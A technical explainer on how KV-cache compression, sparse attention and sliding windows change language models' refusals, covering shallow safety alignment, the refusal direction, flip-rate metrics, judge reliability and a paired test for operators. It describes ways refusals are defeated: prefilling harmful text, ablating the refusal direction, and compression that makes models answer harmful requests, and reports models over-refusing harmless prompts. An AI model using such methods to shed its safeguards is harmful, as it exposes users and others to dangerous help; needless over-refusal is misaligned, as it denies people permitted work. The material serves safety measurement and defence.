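# How cache compression, sparse attention and sliding windows affect a language model's refusals

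## The attention cache, the ways of shrinking it, and how models refuse

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it reads a stored record of the earlier tokens, called the attention cache or KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and in long conversations it can need more memory than the model itself. Operators, the companies and individuals who run language models, therefore approximate the cache by storing it with less precision, deleting or merging parts of it, or letting the model read only some of it. Developers of these methods usually check speed, memory and the quality of ordinary answers. A newer and smaller group of studies examines refusal, testing whether a model that declines to help with a break-in, for example, still declines when the operator uses one of these methods.

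### What the cache stores

The models in question are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, the activation, that the model keeps for every token. Part of the update comes from attention, the step at which a token takes in information from earlier ones. The layer multiplies each token's activation by three learned matrices, which yields three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and the comparison fixes how much of each token's value enters the result. In symbols, with Q for the query, K and V for the stacked keys and values, and d for the number of coordinates in a key:

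softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Attention multiplies the query with each key to get one score per token, then divides the scores by √d so that long vectors do not inflate them. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and these weights are used to take a weighted average of the values. Because the weights add up to one, deleting a token from the cache removes its value from the average and increases the weight of every remaining token. Each layer does this calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads.

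The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model caches them instead of recomputing them for every new token. Agrawal and Mayer (2026), in *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*, divide the work into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, fills the cache and produces the first token of the reply. During decoding, the model adds each further token's key and value to the cache and reads all the others.

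The price is memory. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of its open Llama 3 family, lists 32 layers for the 8-billion-parameter model and 32 heads that divide 4,096 coordinates among them, which makes 128 per head. Groups of four heads share their keys and values, so the cache has to hold only 8 sets per layer. With 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, one token costs

2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 coordinates × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes,

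or 128 KiB. At 131,072 tokens, the longest training sequence in Meta's paper, the cache reaches 16 GiB for a single conversation. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 15 GiB at the same precision, and all users share them, whereas each conversation needs a cache of its own. Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, give the same product as a general formula, though without the leading factor of two. The cache also costs time, since the processor has to fetch all of it for every token it writes.

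### Five ways to save

Rounding, or cache quantization, keeps every token in the cache but stores each number with fewer bits, often 8, 4 or 2 instead of 16. For each block of numbers, the software records the minimum and a step size, (max − min)/(2ᴮ − 1) for B bits, and rounds each number to the nearest level. At 2 bits there are only four levels. The lost precision cannot be recovered. The resulting harm depends partly on outlier channels, coordinates with an unusually wide range, which increase the step size for other numbers in the same block.

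Eviction deletes the cached entries of tokens that look unimportant. *KVarN* (2026) describes two common schemes. H2O keeps tokens that have drawn much attention from later tokens, and SnapKV keeps tokens that draw much attention from the last part of the prompt. The retention rate is the share of entries kept. An evicted entry can't be restored, and Agrawal and Mayer note that the output suffers if the entry was more important than the scheme estimated. Many schemes choose separately for each attention head, so a token evicted from one head may remain in another.

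Merging combines several tokens into one cache entry, usually by averaging their values. The entry keeps some information from each token, but no later step can recover the original values. *SelKV* (Bouyahiaoui, Boutorh and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that an entry standing for m tokens also receives too little attention, by a factor of roughly m, because the softmax weighs it like a single token. In the paper's tests, merging every evicted token raised the score on one question-answering task by 0.92 points and lowered it on a classification task by 4.0 points.

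With sliding-window attention, each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Some versions, such as StreamingLLM, also keep the first few tokens of the text. These tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, and keeping them stabilizes the model. The model can no longer attend to anything between the sinks and the window, and the loss is permanent if the software frees the memory. Traces of the older text can survive in the activations of tokens that attended to it while it was still in the window.

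In sparse attention, each token reads only a subset of earlier tokens, chosen by a fixed pattern or selected afresh at each step. *ResKV* (2026) notes that such systems can keep the full cache. If they do, and they select afresh, the model can skip a token at one step and read it at the next, which makes this the only reversible loss on the list. A token left out by a fixed pattern cannot return in this way.

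Operators can also combine these methods. *Gossamer* (2026), which presents a compression design for models that write out long chains of reasoning, recommends this because each method alone rarely gives strong compression at a fixed quality. A safety test of one method is therefore only partial evidence about a server that combines it with others.

### Imposed and trained-in approximations

An approximation is trained-in if it is introduced before a model's safety training, and imposed if it is introduced afterwards. The shared key-value heads of Llama 3 are trained-in, since the model had them throughout its training. Rounding the cache is normally imposed. In the experiments in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026), for example, the weights stay as the developer released them and only the cache loses precision.

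Some techniques can be built into a model or imposed on it after training. Google's Gemma 2 alternates sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, and it learned to refuse with that design in place. An operator can also impose a sliding window on a model trained with full attention. A single model can have both a built-in technique and an imposed one, as when Bouyahiaoui and colleagues apply their merging method to Gemma 2.

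Whether a restriction is present during training or imposed afterwards matters for refusal because training can adapt the weights only to a restriction that is already there. It also affects the evidence. An operator can switch off an imposed approximation and compare the same model with and without it, but measuring the effect of a trained-in one requires a different model, which will differ in other ways as well.

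### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and doesn't consistently refuse requests. Models learn to refuse during post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers without a reward model, and raises the probability of the preferred answer, here the refusal, relative to the other.

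*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that this process makes existing patterns of refusal more likely and leaves the ability to write harmful text unchanged. The argument extrapolates from studies of reasoning, but an older experiment on refusal suggests the same. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models without safety training. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of Llama-2-7B's answers and 85.4% of Gemma-7B's to be harmful. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a refusal, the models could evidently continue it without having learned to refuse. The harmful share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the words supplied.

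Safety training could thus get most of its effect by teaching only the opening of a response, and Qi and colleagues found signs that it does. They compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained and base models at each position in harmful answers, and most of the difference was in the first few tokens. They called this shallow safety alignment.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect from how models learn. If the base model already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε once a refusal is under way, the gradient of that prediction, which carries the training signal, is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). The later words of a refusal therefore add almost nothing to training. Real models fit the assumption loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the probability climbs steeply after the first positions, but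 for open-ended text even values near 0.5 are high. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another reason. An early token influences every later prediction, so it receives training signal from many terms of the loss, while a late token receives little beyond its own. Only the first explanation requires refusals to be predictable text, and the two could both be true.

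Two years on, the finding has mostly held. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) ran prefilling tests, which start the model's reply with harmful text, on newer models including OpenAI's open gpt-oss. With 25 tokens of harmful text in place, refusal fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, which they class as deeply aligned, fell below 25% at 100 tokens. Training for deeper refusal had moved the failure further into the reply but had not eliminated it. Harm was still detectable in the models' activations, however. When the researchers inserted the assistant header, the few template tokens that normally open the model's turn, partway through a reply, a linear classifier could use the activations there to tell harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy.

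How shallow a model's safety alignment is also depends on how the model was trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of DPO that suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as normal in current models. Its method shifts the effect of training to an explicit assessment that the model writes before it answers.

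### The refusal direction

A second line of work studied how refusal is represented in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens between the request and the reply. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful one to get a candidate vector. They then used a validation set to choose the vector that controlled refusal best with the least disturbance to other behaviour.

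When the component along this vector, called the refusal direction, was removed from every activation, the models gave unsafe answers to many of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they would otherwise have refused. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

Later work still finds that a single direction can control refusal, but also that it is not the only one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, repeats both interventions as a check and finds that removing the direction lowers refusal and adding it raises refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging and found several that work independently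 of one another, as well as cones of directions that all control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions differed clearly (typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical), yet adding any of them raised refusal in much the same way. Removal was more selective, since without the safety direction the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

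In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that in three chat models the last token of the request mainly carried information about whether the request was harmful, while the last template token after it carried the decision to refuse. Leaving out the template tokens cut refusal of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, and by 15 to 17 percentage points in the other two models. According to *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), the refusal signal in some poorly aligned reasoning models stays high throughout the reasoning, then drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Better aligned reasoning models show little or no such drop.

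### Where the cache comes in

These findings suggest how approximating the cache could affect whether a model refuses. The model computes keys and values from its activations, and attention uses them to update the activations of later tokens. An error in the cache can therefore push those activations along a refusal direction or against it. This would matter most at the template tokens and the first words of the reply, because a model that has begun to refuse tends to continue.

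How compression affects the first reply depends on when it happens. A method that compresses once, after prefill, doesn't affect the first token of that reply, because prefill produces that token from the full cache. Xu and colleagues' set-up rounds keys and values before attention uses them, so the error is present from the start. In both cases, the model reads a compressed history in later turns.

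The usual quality checks are poorly suited to detecting these effects. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, averages over many tokens, while refusal depends on a handful. Task scores can also mislead. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues found that moderate eviction considerably damaged the internal representations of Llama and Qwen models but barely changed their accuracy in answering questions. Xu and colleagues measured refusal directly and found that with a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had refused at full precision. Llama-3.1 with a 3-bit cache showed the opposite pattern, with much worse perplexity but only 1.7% of refusals lost. Those figures come from one study of one kind of approximation. For other methods and other model designs, the question remains whether an approximation can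 change what a model refuses while leaving ordinary quality intact.

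## How changes in refusal are measured and monitored

A tester can check whether an approximation changes what a model refuses by sending the model the same harmful requests with the full cache and with the approximated one, then counting the refusals in each run. The refusal rate depends on what total the tester divides by and on who or what decides that a reply is a refusal. Studies of cache compression differ on both points, so their percentages are often not comparable.

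### Counting lost refusals

Each request in such a test has one of four outcomes. The model refuses it both times (call the number of these requests *a*), refuses it only with the full cache (*b*, the lost refusals), refuses it only with the approximated cache (*c*, the gained refusals), or answers it both times (*d*). The flip rate is

flip rate = b / (a + b).

Xu and colleagues call this measure ConditionalFlip. They divide by the number of requests the model refused with a full cache, because only those refusals can be lost. For example, Llama-3.1-8B with a full cache refused 484 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. With a 4-bit cache, it answered about 4 of those 484, so its flip rate was 4/484, or 0.8%.

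The choice of denominator matters more for a model that refuses less. Mistral-7B refused 328 of the same 520 requests with its full cache and lost 50 of those refusals with a 4-bit cache, which is 15.2% of its refusals but 9.6% of all requests. Xu and colleagues define both measures, but their AdvBench table gives the share of refusals in both columns, so readers must calculate the share of all requests from the counts.

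Studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, usually report the attack success rate instead:

attack success rate = harmful answers / all jailbreak prompts.

A separate judge, usually a program, decides which answers are harmful. The harmful-answer rate is the share of all N prompts that get a harmful answer, including prompts that already got one with the full cache. If every reply is either a refusal or a harmful answer, compression changes this rate by (b − c)/N, where b is the number of refusals lost and c is the number gained. Lost and gained refusals therefore offset each other, as they do when a study compares two overall refusal rates.

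Lost and gained refusals can almost cancel out in the overall refusal rate. With a 3-bit cache, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on AdvBench went from 63.1% to 63.5%, but the model lost 56 of its 328 original refusals and must have gained 58 others to end up with 330. More than a fifth of the 520 requests therefore switched between refusal and compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B refused 491 requests instead of 484, even though it lost four of its original refusals. Gained refusals don't offset the harm of lost ones, because they concern different requests.

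Only a paired test, which runs the same requests in both conditions, can measure *b* and *c*. Refusal rates from different prompt sets give only the totals. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired results, detects only a net shift. It takes the requests whose outcome changed and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if losses and gains were equally probable. For Mistral's split of 56 to 58, the p-value is about 0.9, so the test finds no significant net shift. A tester who wants to know how many refusals were lost therefore has to report *b* itself.

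### Who decides what a refusal is

The cheapest way to detect refusals is to search replies for listed phrases. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses a list that includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an", and counts any reply without a listed phrase as a successful jailbreak. Plain text matching would count a harmful answer containing "As an example" as a refusal, and a reply that merely changed the subject as a jailbreak. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases and a minimum length of ten characters, and warns of errors in both directions. It uses the method anyway because it costs nothing per reply and there were about 215,000 replies to score.

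Learned classifiers take more compute and measure something different. HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, comes with a classifier built on Llama 2 13B. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that this classifier takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a reply, and predicts whether the reply is an instance of that behaviour. It doesn't detect refusal, so when a study reports "classifier refusal" from HarmBench, the figure covers every reply without the harmful behaviour, including evasions, answers to some other question and nonsense.

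Mu compared six judges with human labels. On 400 replies to jailbreak prompts, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people in 88.3% of cases. StrongREJECT, in which a language model grades replies against a rubric, reached 89.5%. JADES, which splits the request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each, did best with 92.3%, though the same team built JADES and that data set. A second set contained 330 replies without explicit refusals, of which people considered 73 successful jailbreaks. On this set, the grader from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time, but calling every reply a failure would have been right 77.9% of the time. People agreed with 64.7% of the grader's "successful" labels.

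A model grader's scores also depend on its instructions. Under the StrongREJECT prompt, as reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the grader decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how convincing and how specific it is from 1 to 5. It must choose the higher score when in doubt, which raises the measured success rate. The GPT-4 grader in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* scores replies from 1 to 10 and counts only a 10 as a jailbreak, which lowers the measured rate. A grader may also refuse to grade harmful text, which is why Mu used a model without the usual restrictions.

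The HarmBench classifier tends to label harmless text as harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested it on 200 jailbreak prompts and replies plus 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. The classifier flagged many of the harmless examples, and its false positive rate over the whole set was 26.8%.

Xu and colleagues used WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that labels refusal directly. They checked it on 200 replies against two annotators who did not know which model or cache setting had produced each one. WildGuard matched the agreed human labels in 94.0% of cases, with six errors in each direction, and replacing its labels with human ones changed the flip rates by no more than 2 percentage points. That is accurate enough for a model that has lost 15% or 90% of its refusals, but not for a flip rate of 0.8%, which is smaller than the classifier's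 error rate in the check. Errors may be rarer on ordinary replies, because the sample deliberately included badly damaged models, but when there are only four flips it is sensible to read all four.

### When keyword lists and classifiers disagree

In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters once an operator compresses the cache. Each prompt contained a system message with safety instructions, 2,048 tokens of harmless filler, and one of 200 harmful requests. The filler imitates the retrieved documents or earlier conversation that separates the operator's instructions from the user's request in a real service.

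Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, processed each prompt in full and then replied twice, once with the whole cache and once after the researchers had cut it to the first four tokens plus the latest 30%. The cut deleted most of the filler and nearly all of the system message but kept the request. Because eviction came after prefill, it probably didn't change the first token of the reply.

Refusal measured by the keyword list fell from 98.0% to 80.5% (from 196 requests to 161). It rose from 99.0% to 99.5% when measured by the HarmBench classifier, and from 95.0% to 95.5% by a third judge, Llama-3.2-3B with a grading prompt. Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions stayed at 50.0%, but that is too few questions to rule out a change of several points.

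One annotator then labelled 56 replies to which the keyword list and the classifier had given different labels, and agreed with the classifier on 53. In 51 of the 56, the keyword list had missed a refusal that both the annotator and the classifier identified. Most of these were soft refusals, replies that give no harmful help but contain none of the usual phrases. A second annotator labelled 30 of the replies and agreed with the first on 28.

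This is good evidence that the keyword list was wrong in most of the disputes, but it has gaps. The two main runs produced at most 46 disputes, so at least 10 of the 56 must come from other settings. The annotators also saw only disputed replies, so they would have missed any harmful answer that both automatic judges had passed.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test under other conditions, always comparing the full cache with one cut to about 30%. The table gives the change in percentage points.

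| Setting | Keyword refusal | Classifier refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Main test (Qwen2.5-3B, 2,048 filler tokens) | −17.5 | +0.5 |
| 512 filler tokens | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| No filler | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| No system message | −20.0 | −2.0 |
| SnapKV instead of keeping the latest tokens | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Model weights rounded to 4 bits | −11.5 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit weights | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | −57.0 | 0.0 |
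| Official HarmBench requests | −4.5 | −4.5 |

The gap between the judges appears only with long prompts, and it depends on which tokens the scheme deletes. With SnapKV, which uses attention to choose which tokens to keep, the keyword refusal rate was 98.0% with the same share of the cache kept.

Keyword refusal fell even further when there was no system message to delete, so the loss of safety instructions can't fully explain the drop. Keyword refusal after eviction was higher when more of the initial tokens were protected, rising from 80.5% with 4 protected tokens to 82.0% with 16 and 87.5% with either 64 or 128. Chen and colleagues conclude that losing early tokens in a long context changes the style of refusals, whatever those tokens contain. The results fit that account, but they don't show which early tokens matter or why.

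The models are harder to compare because the runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B also used rounded weights. Rounding the weights of Qwen2.5-3B made its keyword drop smaller, so rounding alone doesn't create the effect. Still, the differences between models in the table could come from their size or family, or from their weight precision.

On the official HarmBench requests, the classifier's refusal rate fell from 97.0% to 92.5% (p = 0.035), although the paper's title says that classifiers hold. For a net loss of nine refusals out of 200, that p-value corresponds to 12 lost and 3 gained, so about 6% of the original 194 refusals flipped. A single p-value of 0.035 is weak evidence among this many comparisons, but two other rows also show losses. With 4-bit weights, the p-value of 0.0625 means that the classifier lost five refusals and gained none. Without a system message, the corresponding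 figures are four and none. Chen and colleagues describe the classifier as staying near its ceiling in both cases, but a small real loss would look like this in a sample of 200.

An operator who relied on keyword counts could get a false alarm or miss an increase in harmful answers. In the main test, the count would have triggered an alarm over replies that people mostly judged to be refusals. On the official requests, the keyword drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.122), but the classifier labeled more answers harmful.

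### Replies that make no sense

Heavy compression can make a model's replies incoherent, and different judges score such text in opposite ways. Keyword matching counts it as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal phrase. The HarmBench classifier detects no harmful behaviour in it, so a study may report it as a refusal. Xu and colleagues instructed their annotators to label garbled text as refusal, and found that WildGuard tended to do the same.

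Llama-3.1-8B gave a strange result at 3 bits. It lost 18 refusals when the researchers rounded only the keys, but only 8 when they rounded the values as well, so the more heavily rounded model appeared safer. For the 16 requests that counted as flips only in the keys-only run, the keys-only replies averaged 1,137 characters and had a perplexity of 2.7 under the unmodified model. With both keys and values rounded, the replies averaged 76 characters and had a perplexity of 15.2. Xu and colleagues conclude that the extra noise had garbled harmful answers, which WildGuard then scored as refusals. An ordinary brief refusal could also be 76 characters long, so the perplexity is better evidence than the length, but neither is a substitute for reading the 16 replies.

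At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, a sign of severe damage. WildGuard classified its replies as compliant for 90.3% of the requests it had previously refused, and as refusals for 97.2% of a set of harmless prompts. A model would be unlikely to help with most harmful requests while refusing nearly every harmless one, so the classifier may have been labeling broken text according to the tone of the request. The human audit is evidence against this, since it put the flip rate at 90.5%. But the refusal label alone doesn't show how usable the answers were.

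A tester can avoid much of this confusion by putting unusable text in a separate category. This would also help with the Llama-3.2-3B result in Chen and colleagues' table, where the keyword list and the classifier disagreed on 122 replies after eviction, more than twice as many as the annotator labelled in the whole study. Either soft refusals or nonsense would explain such a gap.

### Refusing too much

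A test of lost refusals needs to be paired with a test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have a flip rate of zero. Xu and colleagues used XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones (such as how to kill a computer process) and 200 unsafe prompts.

Counting only lost refusals misses over-refusal. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.7% of its AdvBench refusals, but its refusals of safe prompts on XSTest rose from 7.6% to 30.4%. At 2 bits the two problems occur together. Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of the safe prompts, up from 2.0%, and lost 54.9% of its refusals of unsafe ones. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of the ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, rather than a general shift towards caution or permissiveness. Some of the apparent over-refusal may again be garbled text, since Llama's perplexity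 at 3 bits had risen almost fivefold.

Over-refusal can't warn of lost refusals. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B refused 6.8% of the safe prompts, slightly fewer than the 7.2% it refused with its full cache, although it had lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench.

### What a small test can rule out

Finding no flips in a small test says little. If the true flip rate is p, and the requests are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no flips among n baseline refusals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

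(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of n refused requests flips to an answer, the 95% upper bound on the true flip rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The bound is about 6% for 50 requests, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. Xu and colleagues use a slightly more cautious interval, which gives an upper limit of 0.7% for zero flips in 515 requests, compared with 0.6% from 3/n. Even a 0.6% rate would mean 6,000 answers for every million harmful requests that the model used to refuse.

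The n in this formula is the number of requests the model refused with its full cache, which can be much smaller than the number of prompts. Mistral-7B refused only 114 of 320 HarmBench requests, so even zero flips would have been compatible with a flip rate of up to 2.6%. The formula also applies to checks of the method. Xu and colleagues report that doubling the maximum reply length changed none of 50 classifications, which is compatible with a change in up to 6% of cases.

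When a model does lose refusals, a small sample gives only an imprecise estimate of the rate. Qwen2.5-7B, running on the common serving program vLLM, lost 7 of 99 refusals with one 8-bit cache format. This is a rate of 7.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 13.9%.

These intervals account only for the random choice of requests. For Mistral-Small-24B with a 2-bit cache, Xu and colleagues' tables give flip rates of 41.6%, 46.2% and 50.0% on the same 520 AdvBench requests. The interval around the lowest figure ends at 45.9%, so something besides sampling must have differed, perhaps the software or a detail of the rounding. In the same study, a full-precision Qwen model scored 69.5% on an instruction-following test and 64.0% when the researchers repeated the run in a separate software environment. Anyone who compared a new compressed run with an old baseline could have mistaken this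 5.5-point difference for an effect of compression.

### A paired test for an operator

An operator could run a test based on these results for each serving configuration (the combination of model, software and cache settings).

1. Write down the configuration: the model and the precision of its weights, the serving software and its version, the hardware, the system prompt, and the cache format. For eviction, add the scheme, the retention rate, the number of protected initial tokens and the point at which the deletion happens.

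2. Collect harmful requests until the model refuses at least 300 of them with its full cache, which gives an upper bound of 1% if none flip. Add jailbreak prompts and harmless lookalikes. Use prompts as long as those that real users send, and include conversations of several turns, because eviction after the first prompt may affect later replies more than the first one. Length matters for some methods and not for others. Chen and colleagues found an effect of eviction only in long prompts, whereas Xu and colleagues added up to 8,192 tokens of filler before requests with a rounded cache and saw no consistent worsening.

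3. Run the full-cache version twice and the compressed version once, all in the same environment. The two full-cache runs show how many replies change with no compression at all. If the model always picks the most probable next token, they should barely differ. Most services add some randomness, and under such sampling Mistral-7B's flip rate at 4 bits ranged from 14.0% to 18.6% between runs.

4. Score the replies with two judges that make different kinds of error, for example a refusal classifier and a harmful-behaviour classifier. Have a person who doesn't know which cache produced which reply read every flip and every disagreement, and count unusable text separately.

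5. Report the lost and gained refusals as counts, together with the flip rate, its upper bound and the rate of over-refusal. Decide before the test how high a flip rate is acceptable, and repeat the test when any item in step 1 changes.

Human reading of the changed responses takes the most time, and it takes longer the more refusals a configuration loses. If four are lost, a person can read the responses in minutes. If hundreds are lost, the operator can judge the configuration without reading them all.

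### Monitoring a running service

A live service doesn't produce pairs of replies to compare, because each user gets only one reply. The mix of requests also changes from day to day, so a fall in the refusal rate may only mean that users made fewer harmful requests. An operator can instead send a fixed set of test requests through the production server at intervals, or rerun a sample of real requests with the full cache and compare the results.

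The performance figures that operators already watch are a poor substitute for measuring refusals directly. Xu and colleagues showed this with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them to save time. When they rounded the larger model's cache to 3 bits, refusal of AdvBench requests dropped from 87.5% to zero. The share of accepted drafts rose from 38.8% to 43.4%, and speed fell from 25.3 to 24.2 tokens per second, changes unlikely to worry an operator. The entropy of the larger model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, rose more sharply, from 1.29 to 2.26. Monitoring entropy might therefore reveal damage this severe, but the result comes from one pair of Qwen models and doesn't show whether entropy would reveal a loss of 5 or 15% of refusals.

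### Stating the cache settings

A published safety result applies to a running service only to the extent that the service uses the same settings as the test. Developers usually publish these results in a system card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests at release. Other companies may then run the same open model with different cache settings. In the conference summary of their study, Xu and colleagues call cache quantization "a production default" in vLLM and two similar programs. This may be an overstatement, since the automatic setting in their own vLLM test kept the cache at 16 bits. But compressed formats are readily available, and users normally can't tell from a reply which one a provider is using.

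A system card or an outside audit would have to be specific to settle the question. A useful disclosure would name the exact cache format or eviction scheme, the length of the test prompts and the judge, and give the number of baseline refusals behind each percentage. "8-bit cache" is too vague, because Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals with evenly spaced 8-bit levels, but 7.1% and 30.3% with the two 8-bit floating-point formats that Xu and colleagues tested in vLLM. Those two formats differ only in how they divide the bits between the range of a number and its precision. For eviction, a retention rate of 30% is just as ambiguous, because keyword refusal in Chen and colleagues' test fell by 17.5 points under one scheme and stayed the same under another.

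## Why rounding reaches refusal, and how precision can be restored

With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B answered 90.3% of the harmful requests it had refused at full precision, while Gemma-2-9B answered only 0.2%. The two models are similar in size, and the software rounded both caches the same way. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the channels (coordinates of the key and value vectors) that carry refusal are also the outlier channels, whose values span a wide range. From this they derive a test intended to identify which repair a model needs. Several of the repairs work well, but the evidence for the test is much weaker.

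### How one channel sets the step for the rest

The rounding step size, or scale, can be shared across a whole layer (per-tensor rounding), set for each token (per-token rounding, common in serving software) or set for each channel across many tokens (per-channel rounding). Group-64 is a compromise that gives each block of 64 neighbouring channels its own scale.

Suppose one channel in a layer is an outlier whose values span a range of 40, while another channel's values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a range of 1. Four bits allow 16 levels, separated by 15 equal steps. If the two channels share a scale, each step is 40/15 = 2.67. With one level at zero, the nearest other levels are −2.67 and 2.67, so every value in the small channel rounds to zero. If the small channel has its own scale, its step is 1/15 = 0.067 and it can use all 16 levels. The outlier channel's step remains 2.67.

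Per-token rounding has the same weakness, because a token's largest channel still sets the step for all its other channels.

Xu and colleagues generalize the example into a formula. If a number falls at random within a step of width Δ, its squared rounding error averages Δ²/12. Let R be the range of the widest channel, R_c the range of channel c, and b the number of bits. The mean squared error of a number in channel c is then

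- with a shared scale: R² / [12(2ᵇ − 1)²]
- with a scale of its own: R_c² / [12(2ᵇ − 1)²]

Now let S be the set of channels that carry refusal. Averaging the second expression over S and dividing by the first cancels everything except the ranges, so the share of the error that separate scales remove is

PCR_MSE = 1 − mean(R_S²)/R².

If the widest channel has a range of 40, separate scales remove 1 − (1/40)² = 99.94% of the error when the refusal channels have a range of 1, but only 1 − (36/40)² = 19% when they have a range of 36.

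The formula is least accurate for small channels, because Δ²/12 assumes that values spread over many steps. In the example, it gives a mean squared error of 0.59 for the small channel. But if every value in a channel rounds to zero, the error is only the mean square of those values, which is 0.083 if they are evenly spread. Separate scales would still remove 99.6% of this smaller error, so the conclusion holds.

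The large channels raise a more serious difficulty, because the formula does not explain why refusal should fail there. A refusal channel with a range of 36 already uses almost every level of the shared scale, so rounding should preserve it better than most. The formula correctly shows that separate scales would hardly help such a channel. Xu and colleagues first describe these channels as well resolved, but write in their conclusion that the shared scale crushes them.

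### Two further arguments from noise

Perplexity can stay almost normal while refusals disappear, and Xu and colleagues explain this by comparing signal with noise. They define α as the average energy (squared size) per dimension in the refusal directions, divided by the average over all dimensions. The ratio of signal to rounding noise in the refusal directions is then α times the ratio for the whole activation. With α = 0.01, the ratio is 100 times lower for refusal than for the text prediction that perplexity measures.

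They state in their abstract that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable. They get this figure by assuming that α lies between 0.001 and 0.01, but they do not measure α in any model. Their proof also shows that occupying few dimensions does not by itself make refusal fragile. If those dimensions carry more energy than average, as one would expect of outlier channels, refusal is better protected than the rest.

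The other argument is about why refusals collapse so suddenly. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Xu and colleagues suppose that the model refuses each request by some margin m, and that rounding adds random noise of strength σ. The chance that the noise flips a refusal is then Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If many requests have similar margins, a modest increase in noise puts all those refusals at risk at once.

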